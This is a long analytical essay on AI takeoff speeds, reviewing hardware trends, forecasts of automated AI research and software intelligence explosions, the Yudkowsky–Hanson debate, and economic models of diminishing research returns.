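Spending in 2026 doesn't look like the third future either. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% higher than the year before. But that growth has to slow, because nine more years of it would bring their spending close to the world's present output. FutureTech gets a similar result for training alone, which on present trends would cost more than world output by 2040. We can't tell from present figures whether the first or the second future is right, because that depends on how much computation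 the goal requires.

Power use has grown in a similar way. Titan, which came 66 years after ENIAC, drew 55 times as much power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. That is 115 times Titan's draw, after only 14 years. Another 115-fold increase by 2040 would give one site a capacity of 109 gigawatts, about a fifth of what the United States now uses on average. Developers could spread the load over many sites, but they would still need new power stations to supply it.

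### When the machines were ready first

Hardware wasn't always the limit. In 2023, the trend for notable models was about 1.3 × 10^22 training operations. The supercomputer Titan could have done that in 22 days in 2012, for about $1.6 million in today's money, but nobody published the transformer until 2017. Moravec's point that supercomputers go to other work doesn't explain the delay, because a large technology company could easily have paid for the equivalent. It lacked the design and a reason to believe that so large a run would be worth the money.

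The calculation favours the hardware view for earlier decades. If computing prices fell steadily, the same run would have cost roughly $100 million in 2002 and $6 billion in 1992. No one could have trained a model of that size in 1970, whatever their ideas. Hardware therefore looks like the main limit until about 2000, after which ideas, data and confidence mattered more than the price of computing.

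The claim that the ideas came early also depends partly on hindsight. Historians can pick out next-token prediction in 1948 and the perceptron in 1957 because we now know that they worked. At the time they competed with logic programs and expert systems, which had equally respectable origins. Even Moravec, who had rightly argued for raw computing power since 1976, backed the wrong method. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he wrote that more specialised designs seemed much better for robots than neural networks.

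*AI Generations* (2025) argues that new algorithms, rather than hardware, were the limiting factor in AI's early decades. It cites symbolic systems that did useful work with little data or computing power. Those systems contributed little to language models, so they are weak evidence about what held language models back.

The limit on AI progress may be changing again, this time from hardware to ideas. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If AGI arrives when chips are plentiful and ideas are scarce, a large supply of artificial researchers would help much more than the hardware view predicts.

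An AGI that found a better AI design might still need new chips to run it. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the same risk for text diffusion, an alternative to the usual transformer models, because chipmakers now design for transformers. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years, so the AGI might have to wait that long to run its new design.

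## The view that automated researchers would shorten the decades

People who hold this view accept that the step to superintelligence may take as much research as has gone into AI so far, or many times as much. But they expect it to take little calendar time, because AI systems would do the research, in greater numbers than human researchers and much faster. An AGI waiting for new chips could spend the time looking for improvements that work on the chips it already has.

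The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument makes it plausible that each improvement would help produce the next, but it doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because each new design might be harder to find than the last. It also starts from a machine far above human level, so it doesn't cover the progress from AGI to that machine.

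### Research that AI takes over gradually

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes a model in which spending pays for research, and research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. AI starts doing some of the research tasks long before it can do all of them. Davidson guesses that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be doing 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would make the research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect grows as AI takes over more tasks. In his simulations, AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them about 2.5 times as fast with automation as without it.

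Davidson gives that transition a 10% chance of taking less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. Measured from the point when AI can do 20% of AI research, the chance that it takes less than a year falls to 10%. The figures also depend on how hard AGI is to build. His central guess is that training it would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. If that guess were 10^31, he would raise the chance of less than a year from 25% to 40%.

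All these figures concern the years before AGI. Davidson expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people choose to go slower, as he thinks they should. His main reason is the enormous amount of AI labour that AGI would make available for AI research. But he built the model to study the approach to full automation, so it gives this estimate little direct support.

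### A feedback loop on fixed hardware

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks what would happen if computing power stopped growing on the day AI could do all AI research. If progress still accelerated, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

The workforce would be large from the start, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. The chips needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first systems might be slow, though. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

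A toy example shows how the loop could speed up or die out. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AGIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

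Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. In reality, progress would slow as software approached its physical limits.

Software progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Forethought measures this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the research stock. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Forethought's best guess is that r is between 0.5 and 2 with fixed hardware, so either outcome is possible. Even if progress slows, the early gains could be large. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would become about 30 times better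 in a little under a year.

Training could interrupt the loop, since each new generation of a frontier model takes months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain would let them cut a training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. In this view, training time would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

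### AI 2027's four milestones

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that ends in superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the takeoff forecast behind it in April 2025. They assume that AI masters coding in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed from then on. They divide the remaining progress to superintelligence into stages between four milestones.

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research. With 5% of its computing power, a company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.
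- A superhuman AI researcher has the same numbers and speed, but matches the best human researcher in all parts of the work, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best.
- An artificial superintelligence has that kind of lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

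Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate how many years each stretch would take humans working without help from AI. For the stretch from coder to researcher, they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, a 55% chance that it lacks some skills and needs new training exercises to learn them, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, such as learning from fewer examples or judging research that no test can score. They expect humans to need about five years to solve such a problem, because AI has overcome similar barriers within the past decade. If there is a gap, their median for the stretch is four years.

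Kokotajlo and Lifland get their estimate of 19 years for the next stretch by assuming that each doubling of the research stock multiplies the value of an AI researcher's work by the same amount. They put the stock at ten years of work when AI matches the company's median researcher, and guess that humans would need five more years to bring AI up to the level of the best. That takes the stock from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The gap from the best researcher to a superintelligent one is twice as large, so the stock must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 to 22.5 and then to 33.75. That takes 33.75 − 15 = 18.75 years of work.

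The result depends heavily on the guess of five years, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. The same calculation gives 2.3 years at the low end and 394 at the high end, close to their published range of 2.3 to 380.

They treat the stretch from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence as about one and a half more jumps of this size. The calculation gives 80 years with median inputs, and their simulation, which draws the inputs at random, has a median of 95 years. Each jump multiplies the stock again, so the range soon becomes absurdly wide, and they think its upper end of a million years is probably too high.

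### From a century of research to one year

The speed-up factor is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it at 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

At a constant factor of 25, the 19 years of research would take 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 calendar years. But the factor rises from 25 to 250 during this stretch. If it rises by the same percentage for each equal amount of progress, the time is multiplied by (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) = 0.9 ÷ 2.30 = 0.39. The stretch then takes about 0.3 years, which agrees with their simulation. The table applies the same calculation to all three stretches and compares the results with those for a factor that never rises above 5.

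| Stretch | Human-only years, median (80% range) | Speed-up factor | Calendar years | Calendar years at a constant factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 19 |
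| Total of the medians | 118 | | 0.9 | 24 |

The first row leaves out the 15% chance of no gap, which would bring its calendar time down to about 0.3 years.

At a constant 25-fold speedup, the last two stretches would take about nine months and four years. Replacing human researchers with fast copies of the best ones would therefore lead to superintelligence in about five years. A one-year takeoff would require the AI to keep getting better at research until it does in a year what would take unaided humans hundreds or thousands of years.

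The figure of 25 comes mainly from small surveys of AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland base the rise to 250 on survey answers about research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The answers suggest that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above a superhuman one, so the figure rises roughly tenfold (3.25 × 3.25). Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 2,000 by extrapolating the same reasoning to a level no researcher has ever reached.

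The published medians come with very wide calendar ranges. The 80% range for the time from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one is two weeks to 56 years. The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100.

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the same stretch. Their combined median was 11.5 human-only years, well below 19, but they expected the work to take a full calendar year with AI. That implies an average speed-up of roughly 12, compared with about 64 in the calculation above. The two estimates differed more in how much AI would speed up the research than in how much research remained.

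### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a more moderate forecast by using a simulation instead of estimating how long humans would take to reach each milestone. The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds computing power constant. The result depends largely on three guesses.

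- The new workforce makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8.
- Progress then has about a 60% chance of accelerating further, based on a median r of 1.2.
- Software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits.

To estimate the limits, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore reduce the computation needed by about four orders of magnitude, give or take two. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude because a computer can learn from better material than a person does and lacks the brain's biological constraints. They admit that this involves a good deal of guesswork.

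They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make at least ten years' worth. For the same gains within four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. A year's worth means the progress that software and hardware together have recently produced in a year. They attribute half of that to software, so software would have to improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years' worth of progress by itself in one year.

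The one-year figures barely depend on progress accelerating after the initial speed-up. If that speed-up stayed constant, it would have to be at least sixfold to produce three years' worth of progress in one year, and at least twentyfold to produce ten. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, those speed-ups have probabilities of 60% and 17%, almost the same as the published results. In their simulations, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The four-month figures require acceleration, since a constant speed-up would give about 21% for three years' worth of progress and zero for ten. A reader who doubts that AI progress will accelerate can therefore still accept the 60%, but has good reason to reject it if they also doubt the initial eightfold speed-up.

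Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so three years' worth of progress is a thousandfold increase and six years' worth is a millionfold increase. Using a conversion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that a millionfold increase could take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million thinking 120 times as fast as people. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between a median expert and the best, more than *AI 2027* requires of a superintelligent researcher.

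In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that their model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median. One weakness is that earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by the time AI can do all the research. Versions of the model with gradual automation or retraining time support the same broad conclusion. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote for Epoch AI in 2025, are more sceptical and doubt that an explosion would improve efficiency more than tenfold.

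### The model of December 2025

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced their forecasting method at the end of 2025. Their new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), tracks coding labour, experiment compute and research taste separately. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. Once AI does all the coding, a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, so further acceleration has to come mainly from taste.

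Better taste leads to better software, which produces AI with better taste, but good ideas also get harder to find. The model's developers estimate how fast AI's taste would improve from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. The result is less favourable to rapid acceleration than *AI 2027* implied. With Lifland's median settings, and counting only improvements in taste, each doubling of the speed-up factor takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the older model each took about 30% less time than the last.

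If the first doubling took two months, ten doublings would take about six and a half months under the older assumption and more than four years under the newer one. The new model's takeoffs are faster than this comparison implies, because the model also allows computing power to grow. In 38% of its simulations, taste alone makes successive doublings shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

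Lifland adjusts the model's output using his own judgement. The table shows his probabilities for how long it would take to get from an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |
| Three years or more | 57% | 40% |

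He expects the slow takeoffs to be shorter than the model predicts because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because researchers with plenty of AI labour could switch to questions that need fewer experiments. In the slowest simulations, the intelligence explosion dies out and superintelligence arrives only after computing power grows. A commenter who went through the model with its developers reports that its median takeoff is five years, while Lifland's own judgement puts the median at two years and Kokotajlo's puts it at one and a half.

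The new model also moved the expected date of a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to about the end of 2031. Much of the delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old timeline model left out diminishing returns, so it treated a permanent doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of the rate of progress. It also contained a bug that exaggerated the help from early systems.

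In the new model, a later start usually goes with a slower takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if AGI arrives late, a vast amount of computing power will have built up by then, and the first AGI systems may use it so inefficiently that much can be improved. This resembles Hanson's point that a field could wait for cheap hardware and then put millions of researchers to work at once.

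Later updates have mostly concerned the starting date. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the best trend to extrapolate would be how much AI speeds up coders, but that good data didn't exist. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, uses such speed-ups, along with AI companies' revenue, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. A feed of posts from AI Futures Project lists a further update, dated 10 November 2026 and titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An earlier start would not by itself shorten the takeoff, although earlier starts go with shorter takeoffs in the December model.

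### Research taste beyond the human range

One objection to speed-up factors in the hundreds is that some of the work, such as waiting for experiments, may not get any faster, and by Amdahl's law that work would limit the overall speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this limit applies only if researchers run the same experiments as before. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten that half, AI could still more than double the rate of progress by choosing much better experiments.

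The reply is sound, but it makes the forecast depend on how far research taste can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible taste could be at least a thousand times as valuable as the best humans' taste. They see no sign that gains level off towards the top of the human range, and they doubt that the best person alive is at the limit of what is possible. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement above human level, but they don't show how much, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their estimate of the ceiling as highly speculative.

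The commenter who had gone through the December model raised the same problem in mathematical terms. The model assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that every further three standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 again. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would then have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median taste, and the commenter had no idea whether that was realistic.

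One of the developers replied in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the full model includes a ceiling, so taste grows more slowly than this at high levels. He also cited a survey of 12 people, which he advised taking "with a huge grain of salt". Their answers suggest that each standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as lower down. The survey supports the formula within the range people can observe, but the takeoff forecast applies the formula well beyond that range.

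Another commenter doubted that taste is a general ability, arguing that researchers learn it from their experiments and that it goes out of date as the field moves on to unfamiliar problems. An AI could read every textbook and still need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its judgement current. If so, a shortage of chips would slow the growth of taste, and taste couldn't make up for the shortage as easily as the model assumes.

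The evidence for many of the other inputs is also thin. The survey behind the step from 25 to 250 had eight respondents, all friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman researcher, but the two forecasters set it aside, partly because it felt too high. They acknowledge relying heavily on intuition, and argue that there isn't enough evidence to do without it. Because they state their guesses openly, critics can change them and see how the forecast changes. Kokotajlo trusts the newer model less on takeoff than on timelines. In December 2025 he expected little evidence on takeoff within the following year, and thought that finding the right way to model it mattered more than the exact value of any input.

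## The view that few ideas separate AGI from superintelligence

In the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a huge amount of research remains, but AI does it very fast. Other researchers also expect a short takeoff, but because they think little research will remain. They think the hard part is finding a design that can learn and reason about anything, and that a small team could then turn it into a superintelligence, even without help from AI.

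People hold this view with varying confidence. In *If Anyone Builds It*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say "it isn't clear" whether big obstacles remain. Minor changes to present methods might be enough, or the field might need more insights like the ones behind AlexNet. If it does, they expect researchers to find them, partly because private investment in AI was more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012 and there were six times as many research teams. This growth is a reason to expect quick progress, but it doesn't show that few ideas are missing.

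### One way of learning for every skill

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, goes much further. A person can learn to run a restaurant, pilot a robot or design factory equipment without any change to the brain's design. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all use more or less the same learning method. The method can't be very complicated, because about 25,000 genes have to hold the instructions for building both it and the rest of the body.

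Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. To get a language model to run a restaurant, developers might collect thousands of emails and files from restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A machine with this core would learn the trade as a new owner does, so nobody would have to build its skills one at a time. When a critic objected that the world is complicated, Byrnes pointed out that language models can already answer textbook questions about injection-moulding machines, although no AI researcher ever worked on that subject.

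He also expects the new kind of AI to need about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 operations, which would cost about $21,000 at the rental price that MIT FutureTech uses. One commenter doubted this because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one number for each would take about 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming computer's graphics chip can hold.

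The argument from the cortex is good evidence that one system could cover every field. It is weaker evidence that such a system would be easy to find, because a simple method can take a long time to discover. Backpropagation fits on a page, yet researchers took decades to find it and learn what it could do. Byrnes himself notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex and no simulation that does anything useful. He guesses that the new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away.

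His claim that language models can't get there looks less secure than it did in 2025. He expected their ability to stop at existing human knowledge, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 went beyond it. But *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* still includes a "qualitatively different next-generation AI" among its topics. The interview followed the interviewer's surprise at how capable Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had become.

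### Dozens of researcher-years or millions

In the *AI 2027* scenario, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher are running in October 2027, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Byrnes calculated that they would do about 1.6 million researcher-years of work in that month, and asked what they would all be doing every day. He guessed that dozens or hundreds of researcher-years would be enough after a paradigm change, and has since lowered his guess to between 0 and 30.

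Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the scenario, replied that parallel work adds far less than the multiplication suggests. If 330,000 researchers working in parallel achieve only as much as 100 working 50 times as fast, the month's work would equal about 240 years (50 × 57 ÷ 12) for a team of 100, or 24,000 researcher-years instead of 1.6 million. The AI researchers would also have only a month's worth of computing power for their experiments, and much of their effort would go into ideas that failed.

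Lifland estimated that hundreds or perhaps low thousands of researcher-years were going into frontier AI each year. He thought the gap between importantly useful AI and superintelligence was probably larger than one year of progress at that rate. After allowing for diminishing returns, scarce computing power and the inefficiency of parallel work, he estimated that closing the gap would take at least thousands of researcher-years, and likely many more. He gave about a one-in-twenty chance to a takeoff at least as fast as the one Byrnes described.

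The two estimates differ partly because they start from different points. Byrnes starts counting when AI of the new kind first does something important that language models can't. By then its inventors would already have done most of the work, because a system that learns without imitating people has to reach human understanding before it is much use. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and little more to take far beyond it.

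Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new paradigm needs 50,000 researcher-years to become useful and another 30 to become superintelligent. If it is the first AI to reach human level, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 30 researcher-years. If language models reach human level first, the step also includes finding the new paradigm and takes up to 50,030 researcher-years, although the language models could then do much of that work. Byrnes expects them to be helpful tools in the search, not researchers. His very small estimate for the step therefore depends on language models never becoming AGI.

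### No known barrier just above human level

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that nobody has found a reason why building a better mind should suddenly get harder just above human level. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were close to the best possible design. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more scientific work than an average person, though his brain was less than twice as large.

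Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain when an AI with room to improve would improve quickly. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. It doubled only every two minutes, because growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release late. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Like the immediate neutrons, an AI's gains from improving its own code or renting more computers would come quickly, whereas gains that required new chip factories would come late. Yudkowsky expects the quick gains to take an AI a long way, but he doesn't claim to know how much further improvement each gain would produce.

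Human level seems special for language models, though, because they learn from human writing and people have to judge much of their work. Yudkowsky's argument applies better to a machine that learns from its own experience, which is the kind Byrnes expects.

Byrnes also lists advantages that a brain-like AI could add once it reached human level, such as more neurons, faster thinking, greater curiosity, and copies that merge what they have learned. An objection in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano is that developers could use many of these advantages earlier to make up for a worse design, so an AI would reach human level with them already in use. Language models fit this description well, since they already read more than any person could and run as thousands of fast copies. Byrnes replies that slow progress requires some ingredient that takes a long time to improve, and he can't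 think of one that would hold back a brain-like AI just short of superintelligence.

### What the step from ape to human cost

Yudkowsky's main evidence that minds don't get steeply harder to build as they get better comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have much the same overall anatomy, apart from details such as a larger prefrontal cortex. Yet humans can do things that chimpanzees can't, such as travel to the Moon. If such a small change in design can make such a large difference in ability, another small change might too.

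He also finds no sign of diminishing returns in the fossil record. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. Brains also grew as their wiring improved. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, better wiring should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Since brains grew instead, extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

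This is reasonable evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below human level. But the record ends with humans, so Yudkowsky has to assume the trend continues beyond human level.

Humans have larger brains than chimpanzees, so more neurons may explain some of what looks like better design. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to design. He argues that evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. AI offers some support for this view, since developers have recently increased training computation about fourfold every year, and no single increase of that size has produced anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

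Culture is a more serious problem for the argument. Robin Hanson, who has debated takeoff with Yudkowsky since 2008, thinks people surpassed chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate what others had learned. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, so a modest change in the brain could have had an enormous effect, but only once. An AI trained on human writing already has most of that benefit, so a slightly better design wouldn't give it the same gain again.

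Yudkowsky replies to this objection that people may have only just crossed the threshold, since they pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. He also considers the counter-reply that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. The printing press supports his reply, because it came long after language and still changed civilisation a great deal. But none of this shows how much AI systems would gain from better sharing, and the gain would come from cooperation among many of them rather than from a new idea about how to build a mind.

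Evolution's search was also long, even where the result looks small. In a population of N, a mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, about 94% of such mutations disappear and each successful one takes about 875 generations to spread. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. In 300,000 generations, about 340 such mutations could have spread one after another, and many others could have spread at the same time.

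Yudkowsky argues from the slowness of evolution that people should find the same improvements more easily, and he is probably right, because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Still, at half a million individuals per generation, evolution's search covered about 150 billion individuals. The similarity of the two brains shows that the finished change was small, but it is weak evidence of how much searching a designer would need to do to find the next one.

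### Ten insights or thousands

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and met for a public debate in 2011. Yudkowsky believed AI might "foom", meaning that a single system would improve itself within weeks or even hours until it was far more capable than anything else in the world. He thought that about ten insights might separate the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and only one or two might be really important.

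In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that superintelligence would come, but expected it to owe much more to accumulated knowledge and computing power than to a new architecture. He argued that research on innovation finds most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that a tool as broad as intelligence should need more of them than most tools do. Older AI researchers had told him that supposedly new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones.

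People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of some general feature of the mind that a machine could have more of. Hanson answered that brain chemistry or people's choice of partners could produce the same pattern, and that there is little reason to think clever people's brains have a different architecture. Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees can't do science. Hanson replied that they can't do simple jobs in human society either, although they seem clever enough, because most animals refuse to take orders.

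Deep learning took off soon after the 2011 debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. He therefore gave little weight to computing power, which has been central to progress since AlexNet. He also expected AI projects to have trouble using each other's improvements, whereas most of the field now builds on the transformer and a better version helps nearly everyone.

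Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson considered promising. The success of one architecture at so many tasks also seems to fit Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. But language models get their breadth by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, and Hanson had said such content would matter.

The evidence on the number of insights is harder to interpret. The review's author sides with Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. A commenter replied that the main difference was more computing power, along with the engineering needed to use it. In the experiments that compared transformers with older networks, two changes accounted for most of the gain, which favours Yudkowsky, but those changes need a very large scale, which favours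 Hanson.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning also partly fits Yudkowsky's view, since it was a fairly simple idea with large effects. But those effects appeared only once models were much stronger than in 2022, and DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months, so the discovery didn't put one project far ahead of the rest for long. The takeoff Yudkowsky described would require an insight to help the project that found it make the next discovery before competitors caught up.

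## Whether each further advance costs more research

A project that improves its own AI keeps accelerating only if its AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. The evidence on how quickly research gets harder comes from economists' studies of other fields and from measurements of AI software.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as a field's yearly rate of improvement divided by its effective number of researchers. They calculate the effective number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so spending on equipment counts as extra researchers.

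The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 94%.

The table gives their results for several fields. It uses a variant of the method that divides spending by GDP per person instead of wages, which makes the fall for chips about elevenfold. The economists made two estimates each for corn and cotton.

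| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | Halvings for each doubling of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 16 | 2.6 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 12 | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 28 | 1.5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.7% or −5.0% | 8 or 14 | 6.3 or 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.2% or +2.4% | 32 or none | 1.6 or none |

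Research productivity fell almost everywhere, but the last column matters most for takeoff. Chip research became harder faster than agricultural research did, yet the extra effort produced far more progress. An 18-fold increase in researchers, or about four doublings, produced roughly 21 doublings in chip density. Corn researchers had to work much harder for each small gain in yield.

### When more AI researchers outrun harder problems

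Economists often use a simple formula for this. If A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research effort, then

growth rate of A = c × L^a × A^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how well extra researchers add up. It equals 1 if twice as many make progress twice as fast, and is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves, and corresponds to the last column of the table. The returns to research are r = a ÷ b. With a = 1, this matches the earlier definition of r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the research stock.

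While people do the research, L depends on how many researchers the field can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − b). As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 (that is, if a is larger than b) and falls if r is below 1.

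If a = 1 and r = 2, then b is one half. After one doubling, there are twice as many researchers, but each is 0.71 times as productive as before. Together they make progress 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table also shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month.

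| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |

The forecast changes gradually as r crosses 1. With r at 0.9, the ten doublings would take about 14 months, which most people would still call a fast takeoff. The forecast is most sensitive to r well below 1, where a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 80 years. Above 1, even large differences in r change the total time by only a few months.

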